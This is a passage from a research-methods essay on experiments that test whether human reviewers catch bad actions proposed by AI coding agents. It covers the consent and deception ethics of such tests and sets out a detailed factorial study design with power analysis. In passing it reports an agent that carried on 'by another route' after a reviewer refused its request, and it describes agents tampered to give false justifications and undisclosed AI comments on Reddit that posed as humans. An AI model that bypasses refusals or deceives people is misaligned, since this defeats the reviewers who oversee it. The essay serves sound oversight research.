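| Fatigue | Supervised session of at least two hours, with a comparison group that joins for the final block | Whether reviewers who choose their own breaks avoid the decline |
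| Habituation | A few requests each weekday for several weeks on people's own devices, with a fixed or changing design | Whether hundreds of requests a day have a stronger effect |

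## Consent, deception and harm in these studies

Telling reviewers that some requests are planted gives them a reason to look harder than they would at work. If researchers don't tell them, the reviewers agree to take part without knowing something that might have led them to decline.

Informed consent conflicts only partly with keeping the traps secret. Reviewers become more alert mainly when they know that there are traps, what the traps look like and when to expect them. Their decision to take part probably depends more on how long the session lasts, how tiring or unpleasant it is, and who will see their results. Researchers can disclose nearly all of these details about the session without spoiling the study.

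### When research codes allow deception

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles that a national commission published in 1979. According to the text in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* (HHS is the US health department), researchers may withhold information from participants only if three conditions hold:

- The research truly can't achieve its goals without doing so.
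- The undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.
- There is an adequate plan to debrief participants, where appropriate, and to share the results with them.

Researchers must answer direct questions truthfully and never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation. A reviewer may well ask whether some of the requests are fake, and an honest reply is that some details have to wait until the end of the study. Researchers should record who asked, because those reviewers may have been suspicious from then on.

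The commission also distinguished disclosure that would invalidate a study from disclosure that would merely inconvenience the researchers. Researchers comparing two approval screens can often tell all participants that some requests are bad without invalidating the comparison, since both groups know the same thing. The same disclosure would probably invalidate an estimate of how often programmers catch bad actions during ordinary work.

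*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) applies the Belmont principles to computing research and lists the conditions under which US rules let an ethics board waive consent. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should be told more afterwards whenever appropriate. Boards often require researchers to tell people later that they were studied and to let them have their data destroyed.

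The American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires a study's expected value to justify the deception. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers should explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection. The association is revising the code, so researchers should check which version applies. The association's *Ethics Committee Presents* lists the current draft as a topic for its August 2026 convention.

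In an office, the first reviewers to learn about planted requests may warn their colleagues, so the latest permitted time for debriefing matters. Waiting until everyone has finished prevents this, but it leaves early participants with a false belief for longer. In studies of manipulation, that delay can harm participants. Many of those fooled by a tampered agent told Li and colleagues that they trusted such agents more than before.

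The APA code also requires researchers to let deceived participants withdraw their data, and Athabasca University's *Principle E* recommends telling them explicitly that they can. Withdrawals can bias the results. Suppose half of 100 reviewers catch 80% of bad actions and the other half catch 40%, for an average of 60%. If ten of the weaker reviewers withdraw their data out of embarrassment, the average rises to 62%. If most of these withdrawals come from the group that worked for two hours, the study will understate the effect of fatigue. Researchers can limit this bias by offering the choice before showing anyone a score, and by reporting how many people withdrew from each group.

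### Flawed patches for Linux

The closest precedent for planting bad actions in real reviewers' queues involved code submitted by people. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to show that harmful code could get through review. Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quotes the Linux advisory board's finding that the researchers used false identities.

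The university's ethics board exempted the project from full review after the researchers argued that they were studying the patching process, not individuals' behaviour. They appear to have approached the board only after sending the patches. The exemption is hard to defend. As Dittrich and colleagues explain, US rules count someone as a human subject if researchers obtain data about them by interacting with them. Sending a maintainer a flawed patch and studying the reply looks very much like that. Nine years before the dispute, *The Menlo Report* had warned that boards with little computing expertise might wrongly exempt such projects. It also urged researchers to ask whether a project could harm people, not only whether those people count as subjects.

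The dispute became public in April 2021, when a maintainer received more poor patches from the same group. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes the reaction. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on". He prepared to remove 190 earlier patches from university addresses, set aside another 68 for manual checks, and advised colleagues to reject the university's future submissions by default. The university's computer science department suspended the research.

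Much of this suspicion turned out to be misplaced. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the advisory board found that the recent patches appeared to be honest attempts to fix bugs. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that the deceptive project included only four patches, one of which was valid, and that none got past review. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, had asked the researchers to disclose the flawed patches and withdraw their paper, and they withdrew it within days.

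The University of Minnesota researchers defended their study in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They wrote that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout" for the flawed patches, that no flawed patch had entered the code, and that they had never meant to introduce a vulnerability. But they apologised for wasting the maintainers' time and accepted that they should have found a way to consult the community.

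The defence is insufficient because some people could have known about the test even though the patch reviewers couldn't know which patches were flawed. A few project leaders could have agreed to a test at an unannounced time and stood ready to stop any flawed patch. Leaders can't consent for every maintainer, but they could have announced months ahead that tests might happen and let people opt out.

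The benefit was also small. Three flawed patches might show that bad code can get through, but they are too few to measure how often it does. The harm spread beyond the people who read the flawed patches to newcomers with good ones. Edge quotes another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, who said the episode had made him "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes" from strangers.

Debriefing also risked exposing the participants. Kernel developers wanted to see the flawed patches, but publishing them would have identified the maintainers who had replied on a public mailing list. The researchers said they would get the maintainers' consent before publishing. A company that publishes examples from its approval logs could expose its reviewers in the same way.

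According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the advisory board recommended working with researchers to write a guide to best practices. That is a better remedy than a ban, because a community that helps set the terms of a test has less reason to treat it as an attack.

### Undisclosed AI on a Reddit forum

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed another experiment. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there, from accounts that passed as human. Some comments described invented personal experiences, with one account posing as a survivor of sexual assault and another as a trauma counsellor. To personalise the comments, the researchers also used an AI model to guess some users' age, gender and political views from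 their earlier posts.

A university ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024. The university later said the committee had considered this part of the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

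They asked the university to prevent publication. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block the paper, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. After a public outcry and a legal threat from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before such experiments.

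The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. They also said society needs to know how persuasive AI can be, because malicious groups could use it in the same way. The moderators replied that people came to the forum to talk to other people and had not volunteered as test subjects. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum without posting any comments there.

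OpenAI's method is not a full substitute, because it measures how convincing raters find an argument, not whether the person who posted the opinion changes their mind. But there are other ways to study whether people change their minds with their consent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave participants a chatbot that argued covertly, after all of them had agreed to join a study where they might see persuasive material.

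The case for secrecy also doesn't justify the invented identities. Readers may reasonably treat a survivor's testimony as evidence, so when a comment persuaded someone with invented testimony, its success reflects the lie as much as the AI's persuasive ability. Removing those identities would have made the experiment less harmful and easier to interpret.

### What an ethics board can settle

An ethics committee reviewed the Zurich project before it began, while the Minnesota researchers apparently got their exemption only after sending the patches. Neither decision made the study acceptable to the people affected. Review boards are still useful, because researchers are poor judges of whether their own deception is necessary.

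Recent agent studies differ in how much outside review they had. Li and colleagues had a review board's approval to conceal the tampering, and they told every participant about it afterwards. Yan had no access to a board, so none judged whether the consent screen, which described a study of collaboration with an AI assistant, left out too much. The lack of review doesn't show that anyone was harmed, since the simulation touched no real accounts and participants could leave by closing the page. But an independent researcher who wants to plant requests in real work should find an outside board first, because the risks there are greater and harder to see.

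### Employees who can't easily refuse

An online volunteer who dislikes a study can close the page, but an employee whose manager suggests taking part may worry about seeming uncooperative, even if the consent form says participation is voluntary. The Belmont Report warns that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority, especially when they could impose penalties.

Researchers should therefore send the invitations themselves and not tell managers who accepted. A two-hour absence is easy to notice, so people who decline could spend the same two hours on another activity away from their desks. That way, colleagues can't tell who took part. Researchers should also avoid choosing temporary contractors just because they are available, since these workers may find it hardest to refuse.

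The APA code allows researchers to skip informed consent in some studies of how well an organisation works, provided that the study poses no risk to anyone's employability and protects confidentiality. Planting bad actions in live work might meet those conditions if the company saw only overall results, but not if managers could look up who had approved a planted action. Employment and data protection laws may require more than the code does.

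Individual scores would often mislead managers. If every reviewer in a company has a 70% chance of catching each bad action, and each sees ten planted ones, about one reviewer in seven will catch five or fewer by chance. A manager who saw these results might discipline people who are no worse than their colleagues.

Reviewers' scores are safer if the researchers keep them outside the company and report only averages for large groups. With a team of three, a manager may be able to guess who pulled the average down. The researchers need to keep a link between names and results until the deadline for withdrawing data, and then they can destroy the link.

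Mitchell and colleagues suggested using planted errors to find out when a reviewer needs a break, which requires each reviewer's results in real time. A company could run such a system openly as a working tool, but it shouldn't recruit people for anonymous research and later use their results to supervise them. Dittrich and colleagues state that consent to one use of data doesn't cover another.

### Exhaustion and distressing material

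A fatigue study deliberately tires people to make them worse at their task. Two more hours of reviewing is probably a minimal risk for people who already review requests all day, but keeping them awake overnight would not be. Researchers also have to consider participants' safety afterwards, for example by offering a rest or a taxi to someone who planned to drive home.

Hiding the exact finishing time is a useful precaution in fatigue studies, but participants need to know the expected duration before they consent. Researchers can meet both needs by telling participants that the session may last up to three hours, stopping it at an unannounced time within that limit, and paying everyone for the full three hours.

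Participants must also be free to leave early. If pay depends on finishing, exhausted people may stay against their better judgement, so paying for the time worked is fairer. But the most tired reviewers may then leave first, and data from those who remain will understate fatigue. Researchers should report when people left and analyse their decisions up to that point.

Some reviewers check AI output that includes violence or abuse. A study can conceal which items are planted, but it should disclose that such material may appear, because participants need to know about that risk. Most questions about approval don't require violent or abusive material. A command that deletes the wrong folder can test fatigue just as well as a disturbing image, and is much less likely to upset anyone.

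Distress can also come from the mistake itself. A reviewer who believes they have just wiped a colleague's work may panic, then feel humiliated on learning it was a test. Dittrich and colleagues describe an argument for skipping the debriefing in studies of deceptive emails, because people may suffer more from learning about the deception than from the deception itself. This argument is weak for studies of reviewers, because someone who never learns that they approved a harmful command may go on trusting the agent. A good debriefing explains that many careful people missed the same request and shows what would have revealed the problem.

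### Harm to people outside the study

A planted request can hurt people who never agreed to take part in the study. If a reviewer approves a planted command to email customer records and the system carries it out, the customers are harmed. Dittrich and colleagues ask researchers to consider everyone a computer system affects, including people who are not research subjects.

Changing only the text of a request, as Anthropic did in its study of paid testers, keeps the dangerous command from running. But when the reviewer clicks "allow", the agent's original command may run without anyone having read it. Researchers could prevent this by stopping the original command and presenting it again for a proper decision.

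Even a planted request that can't run may cause trouble. A security team that finds it in the logs could mistake it for an attack and shut down a system. Planted requests may also make reviewers stricter with real ones. If reviewers reject 5% of acceptable requests instead of 3%, a team that handles 500 acceptable requests a day will reject ten more, and some may be urgent. A few people outside the study should know about it, be able to identify planted requests at once, and have the authority to end the study.

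### Three ways to reduce the conflict

Researchers have three main ways to respect consent and prevent harm without revealing which requests are planted. Each has some cost in validity:

| Approach | What it involves | Main cost in validity |
|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure | Participants learn that the study will keep some features hidden until the end | They may suspect traps and become more alert |
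| Advance consent to unspecified tests | Employees agree that planted requests may appear at some point over several months | Those who agree may differ from those who refuse |
| Sandboxed execution | Commands run in an isolated copy that can't affect real files or people | Reviewers who know that nothing is at stake may take less care |

Partial disclosure suits short experiments. *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, William & Mary's university guidance for researchers, recommends using the consent form, whenever possible, to tell people that a study involves deception or incomplete disclosure. Everyone in the experiment gets the same statement, so it shouldn't create a difference between randomly assigned groups, but it could still hide one. For instance, if the statement makes tired reviewers suspicious and that keeps them alert, the study will find less fatigue than there is at work.

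Researchers can test how much secrecy they need by piloting a less deceptive version of the procedure, as Athabasca University describes. In a study of reviewers, they might tell half of the pilot participants that some requests are planted, and tell the other half only that some details will be explained later. If both groups perform alike, the main study can be open about the planting. But a small pilot can't establish that they do. With about 36 people per group and ten bad actions per person, it could miss a true difference of ten percentage points in catch rates.

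Advance consent is better for live work, because people may stop thinking about a test that could come at any time in the next six months. Researchers can check this by randomising how long after consent the first planted request appears. Selection bias is a harder problem. Suppose 60% of a company's reviewers agree to take part and catch 80% of bad actions, while those who refuse would catch only 60%. The study will report a catch rate of 80%, but the company's average is 72%. Estimates of decline are less biased if both groups get worse by about the same amount.

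A sandbox prevents harm but doesn't solve the problem of consent, so researchers should combine it with one of the other approaches. If reviewers know about the sandbox, a bonus that shrinks with each bad action they approve can restore some of the stakes. If they don't know, their behaviour is more realistic, but hiding the sandbox adds a second deception. Researchers should then immediately tell anyone who seems to have caused a disaster that it happened in a sandbox. This reveals the test and makes that person's later decisions unrepresentative, so each person can provide only one such mistake.

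## A worked study that separates the causes

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time, and sometimes skipping review when short of time. One person could do all three in an afternoon, and an approval log would not distinguish them.

Researchers can separate the causes by removing them one at a time and checking whether reviewers' judgement recovers. The study below is an original proposal for testing all five main suspected causes this way in a single study. Nobody has run it, and its planning figures are assumptions.

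| Suspected cause | What should undo it | How the study tests this |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Rest | A random half of reviewers rest before the last block |
| Complacency | Visible failures by the agent | A random half work with an agent whose harmless commands sometimes fail |
| Habituation | A request that looks different | A random half get a new design in the last block |
| Time pressure | A longer deadline | A random half have a short deadline in the middle blocks only |
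| Manipulation | Removing the false justification | Every reviewer sees some bad actions with a false justification and some without |

### The session

The 240 reviewers all use coding agents at work and have passed a test on the written rules for the task. Each judges 160 proposed actions in four blocks of 40. The commands run in a sandbox. A new request arrives every 45 seconds, so the reviewing takes two hours, which gives fatigue time to develop. The fixed pace also keeps reviewers with a short deadline from finishing early. Between requests, the reviewers fix bugs in another program, because complacency may not appear without a side task.

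Of the 40 actions in each block, two (5%) are bad, four are near-miss lures, and 34 are routine. The 5% rate is a compromise between realism and precision. The main analysis compares the bad actions with the lures so that it can detect a change in the threshold (c).

Each reviewer sees eight bad actions from a pool of 48. Across reviewers, each action appears equally often in every block, so a difficult pair in the last block can't be mistaken for a decline in reviewers' performance.

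In the study, the agent drops any action that a reviewer rejects. Real agents can be more persistent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued by another route. But if the study's agent tried again, strict reviewers would see more bad actions than lenient ones.

The conditions work as follows:

- **Track record:** For half of the reviewers, one in five approved commands fails with a harmless error message. The others get equally frequent notices about the network connection. The failures continue throughout the session, because the results of Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single failure keeps people alert only briefly.
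- **Deadline:** Everyone has 40 seconds per request in the first and last blocks. In the two middle blocks, half of the reviewers have only ten. Participants took a median of 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, so ten seconds should rush most people.
- **Rest:** After the third block, half of the reviewers rest for 15 minutes. The others go straight on and get their break at the end.
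- **Appearance:** In the last block, half of the reviewers get a new request design. The others get an equally noticeable change elsewhere on the screen.
- **Justification:** In every block, one of the two bad actions comes with a false justification that other information on the screen disproves. Half of the lures come with an equally persuasive justification that is true.

Researchers use a factorial design, assigning the first four conditions independently of each other, which produces 16 combinations with about 15 reviewers each. The main comparisons combine these small groups. To estimate the effect of rest, for example, researchers compare all 120 reviewers who rested with all 120 who didn't, and both groups contain the same mix of the other conditions.

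### The statistical model

With only two bad actions per block, researchers can't calculate a useful sensitivity score (d′) for each person in each block. They can instead fit one model to all the decisions. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to do this for experiments in which people judge whether others are lying. The basic equation is

z(chance of rejection) = −c + d′ × B

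where B is +½ for a bad action and −½ for a lure. Statisticians call the z conversion a probit.

Suppose reviewers reject 70% of bad actions and 20% of lures, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. For a bad action, the right-hand side is −0.16 + 0.68, or 0.52, which is z(70%). For a lure, it is −0.16 − 0.68, or −0.84, which is z(20%). The equation therefore contains the same information as the two rates, but researchers can now let d′ and c depend on the circumstances of each decision:

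d′ = starting level + block + record + (record × block) + deadline + rest + appearance + justification + reviewer

c = the same terms, with different values, + action

The terms have these meanings:

- **Block** is the change since the first block. Each later block has its own value, so the model doesn't assume a steady decline.
- **Record** is any difference between the two track-record groups that exists from the start.
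- **Record × block** is the extra decline among reviewers whose agent never visibly fails. This is the test for complacency.
- **Deadline**, **rest** and **appearance** apply only to reviewers in those conditions, and only in the blocks where the conditions differ.
- **Justification** is the difference between actions that come with a persuasive justification and those that don't.
- **Reviewer** is how far a person is from the average, both at the start and in how much they decline.
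- **Action** is how suspicious a particular action looks to everyone.

The reviewer and action terms are "random effects", meaning the model treats the reviewers and actions as samples from larger populations. The other terms are "fixed effects", which are averages across those populations. A model with both is a mixed-effects model.

Leaving out the random effects would make the results look too certain. Zloteanu and Vuorre analysed simulated data in which 106 people each judged 40 statements. Even with more than 4,000 judgements, the 95% interval for average d′ ran from −0.35 to 0.38, because both people and statements varied so much. The model also bases its estimate of each reviewer's performance partly on everyone else's data, so researchers don't need to correct scores of 0% or 100%.

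Complex models sometimes fail to produce a stable estimate. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a perception study that used the same kind of model, let effects vary between people only when the software gave no warnings. That is practical, but dropping the term that lets reviewers decline by different amounts will make the average decline look more certain than it is. Researchers should decide in advance what order to drop terms in, with that term last.

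### How large a decline the study could detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

With 240 reviewers and two bad actions each, every block contains 480 decisions about bad actions. At a catch rate of 70%, the standard error of the change from the first block to the last is

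√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 480 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 480) = 3.0 percentage points

The study could therefore detect an average fall of about 8 points.

To test for complacency, researchers have to compare that fall between the two track-record groups. Each group has only 240 bad decisions per block, and the calculation now involves four catch rates instead of two:

√(4 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 240) = 5.9 percentage points

The two falls would have to differ by about 17 points for the study to detect the difference. Detecting a difference of 8 points would take four times as many reviewers, or 960.

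An interaction is a difference between two differences. Gelman argues that interactions are often about half as large as the average effect, in which case detecting one takes a sample 16 times as large as detecting the average effect. Suppose reviewers lose 8 points on average, but those with the flawless agent lose 4 points more than the others. This study would have only a 10% chance of detecting that 4-point difference. If it did, the estimate would be about 14 points on average, more than three times the true difference.

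The study has better odds if visible failures prevent the decline completely. If reviewers lose 17 points with the flawless agent and none with the one that visibly fails, the average fall is about 8 points and the difference is 17, so the study has a good chance of detecting both. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* stresses that the required sample depends on this pattern. If failures prevented 70% of a 17-point decline instead of all of it, the chance of detecting the difference would drop from 80% to about 50%. In a similar example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a two-group study needs 100 people to find an effect, but showing that a second factor removes 70% of that effect takes 800.

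The other comparisons are easier because they don't require calculating the difference between two falls in catch rate. Reviewers who rest and reviewers who don't receive the same treatment until the last block, so researchers can directly compare the two groups' catch rates in that block.

| Comparison | Bad decisions compared | Detectable difference if decisions are independent | If one reviewer's decisions are correlated (ρ = 0.1) |
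|---|---|---|---|
| False justification or none | 960 and 960 | 5.9 points | 5.6 points |
| First block or last | 480 and 480 | 8.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Short deadline or long, middle blocks | 480 and 480 | 8.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Rest or none, last block | 240 and 240 | 11.7 points | 12.3 points |
| New appearance or old, last block | 240 and 240 | 11.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Difference in fall between track records | Four sets of 240 | 16.6 points | 15.7 points |

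These figures are for the catch rate. Detecting a change in d′ requires an effect about a quarter larger, because d′ also depends on how often reviewers reject lures, which varies by chance too.

A small study can leave even the direction of an effect uncertain. In a real experiment, Hossain and colleagues compared their new approval screen with a chronological log of the same facts. Each version had 20 participants and 120 bad requests. After adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

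### Correcting the figures by simulation

The last column of the table adjusts for the similarity among each reviewer's decisions. This similarity makes comparisons within the same reviewers more precise and comparisons between different reviewers less precise.

The table still assumes that everyone declines by the same amount. If individual declines have a standard deviation of 20 points, the detectable difference between track records rises from 15.7 to about 17.3 points. False justifications may also be more convincing for some actions than for others. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* warns that the available formula for studies with both people and items covers only one factor with two levels, and recommends simulation for more complicated designs.

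Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain how to simulate a study before collecting data. For this one, the steps would be:

1. Choose the smallest effect worth finding, along with plausible amounts of variation between reviewers and between actions.
2. Create 240 imaginary reviewers and 48 imaginary bad actions, and add the lures.
3. Calculate the chance that each reviewer rejects each action, and use a random number to decide whether they do.
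4. Fit the planned model to the imaginary data and record whether it detects the effect.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often the effect was detected.

For example, an average reviewer has a 70% chance of catching an average bad action, which is 0.52 on the z scale. Suppose the computer simulates a reviewer who is 0.30 more lenient than average and an action that looks 0.40 less suspicious than average. Subtracting both from 0.52 gives −0.18, so this reviewer has a 43% chance of catching this action.

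If only 650 of 1,000 simulated studies detect the effect, power is about 65%, and the researchers need more reviewers or more bad actions. They should repeat the simulation with different assumptions, since nobody knows in advance how much reviewers vary. Kumle and colleagues also suggest setting the effects to zero. If much more than 5% of those runs still detect an effect, the analysis is flawed.

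The simulation should vary the number of actions as well as the number of reviewers. If the study used only eight bad actions, even thousands of reviewers couldn't show that the results hold for other bad actions.

### Piloting and preregistration

A pilot with about 24 people can show whether the task works. Rested reviewers with enough time should catch roughly 70% of the bad actions, and ten seconds should feel short. The pilot should also check that experienced reviewers agree on which actions break the rules, because *Oversight Has a Capacity* reported only moderate agreement about risk in its modelling. Researchers should rewrite or drop any action that reviewers keep disagreeing about.

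The pilot can't show how large the decline will be, because with 48 bad decisions per block the margin of error would be about 18 points. Researchers should also leave pilot participants out of the main results, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with six people after changing their interface and tasks.

Before the main study, the researchers should preregister it by publicly recording their hypotheses and analysis plan, including the main comparison for each cause. With five tests at the usual 5% level and no real effects, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant. The Holm correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on. At the strictest level, the detectable difference between track records rises from about 17 points to 20. After Yan applied this correction, rules written in advance still blocked significantly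 less overreach than approval of every action, but the difference between those rules and the AI model was no longer significant.

The plan should also state the largest decline that would be unimportant. Without that limit, researchers can't treat a non-significant result as evidence that reviewers did not get worse. Yan set no such limit for how often the agent completed its required actions, and so could not claim that the three permission systems were equivalent on that measure. With 480 bad decisions per block, the margin of error for the average decline is about 6 points. If the study found no change, it could rule out a decline of 10 points but not one of 5.

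### Exclusions, dropout and stopping

Online studies often exclude people who answer suspiciously fast. Here that would remove some of the reviewers whose decline the study is meant to measure. Suppose 24 of the 240 reviewers stop reading by the last block and approve everything, while the rest still catch 70% of bad actions. The overall catch rate in that block is 63%, but excluding the 24 raises it to 70% and hides the decline. Researchers should therefore screen people before the session and afterwards exclude only repeat participants and sessions with technical failures.

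Dropout can hide a decline in the same way. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the two missing outcomes both came from the sixth and final task. If 24 of the 240 reviewers leave before the last block and the rest catch 70%, the catch rate for all 240 could have been from 63% to 73%. Researchers should report this range and count every reviewer in their assigned group. They should also wait until a reviewer has finished the third block before assigning rest and appearance, so that people who leave earlier can't make those groups differ.

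The plan should also allow for dropouts. If the pilot suggests that one in nine people will leave, the researchers could enroll 270 and then stop recruiting, whatever the results look like. Checking the results five times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Recruitment should also continue in all groups at once, to avoid the problem Yan created by adding people to only one.

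### Reading the results

These invented catch rates show how the comparisons would work together:

| Comparison | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C | Pattern D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Last block: no rest / rest | 55% / 75% | 65% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 60% / 70% |
| Last block: old look / new look | 65% / 65% | 65% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 60% / 70% |
| Last block: agent never fails / sometimes fails | 65% / 65% | 55% / 75% | 75% / 75% | 65% / 65% |
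| Middle blocks: 40 seconds / 10 seconds | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 75% / 60% | 70% / 70% |
| All blocks: no justification / false justification | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 80% / 62% | 70% / 70% |

Pattern A points to fatigue, because rest restores the catch rate and nothing else affects it. Boredom is still possible, since a break relieves that too. The researchers would also need to check how often reviewers rejected the lures. If reviewers rejected 20% of lures in the first block but only 8% in the last block without a rest, their d′ would be unchanged, and they would only have become more willing to approve.

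In Pattern B, reviewers get worse only if their agent never visibly fails, and neither rest nor a new design helps. They are probably checking less because of the agent's good record. To find out whether they check too little, the researchers would have to add a penalty for missed bad actions, as in the separate test for complacency.

Reviewers in Pattern C miss more when hurried, recover as soon as they have more time, and are easier to mislead when the agent gives a false reason. They don't get worse over the session. An employer with these results should give reviewers more time and better evidence, and shouldn't expect extra breaks to help much.

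Pattern D, in which a rest and a new design each reverse part of the loss, is ambiguous. Reviewers could be both tired and habituated, but either cause alone might produce the same pattern. Habituation alone might do so because a rest also lets attention to a familiar prompt recover, and tiredness alone might because a new design may relieve boredom.

Chance could easily make Pattern D look clearer than it is. The study has roughly a 64% chance of detecting each 10-point improvement, so nearly half the time only one would be significant, even though the true effects are the same size. Data Colada describes the mistake of inferring a real difference from such a result. To avoid this mistake, the researchers would have to compare the two improvements directly. A better follow-up would mix familiar and unfamiliar designs throughout the last block, since only tired reviewers should do badly on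 both.

### A cheaper series of studies

Each session would take about three hours, including practice, breaks and debriefing. For 240 people, that is 720 hours, or $43,200 at $60 an hour.

Some of the questions don't need such long sessions. Researchers could test deadlines with about 135 people and false justifications with about 60, in online sessions of under an hour. A third study could test only whether reviewers decline over two hours, not why. If 20% of the actions were bad, about 70 people would be enough to detect a fall of 10 points, even if the decline varied considerably from person to person. The three studies together would take about 400 hours, and each would be easier to run and interpret than the combined design.

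If the third study finds no meaningful decline, there is little reason to test rest, appearance and track record as remedies. If it does find one, testing each remedy in a separate study of 240 people would take 2,160 hours, while a factorial design could test all three on a single group of 240 in 720 hours. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a similar saving in a trial that tested seven components of a depression treatment with 632 people. Testing each component in its own two-group trial with the same power would have required about 632 people per trial.

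The combined design also lets researchers compare the sizes of the effects, since the same kinds of people judge the same actions. Comparisons across separate studies would be unreliable if the participants, session lengths and rates of bad actions differed. But each estimate from the combined design is an average over the other conditions. If rest helped only reviewers who had the flawless agent, the average benefit would be half the benefit to those reviewers, and the study would probably be too small to show that the others hadn't benefited.

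It therefore makes sense to run the three smaller studies first. The 240-person design would be worth its cost only if they showed a decline that needed explaining, and the researchers could then base its simulations on real data about how much reviewers vary.
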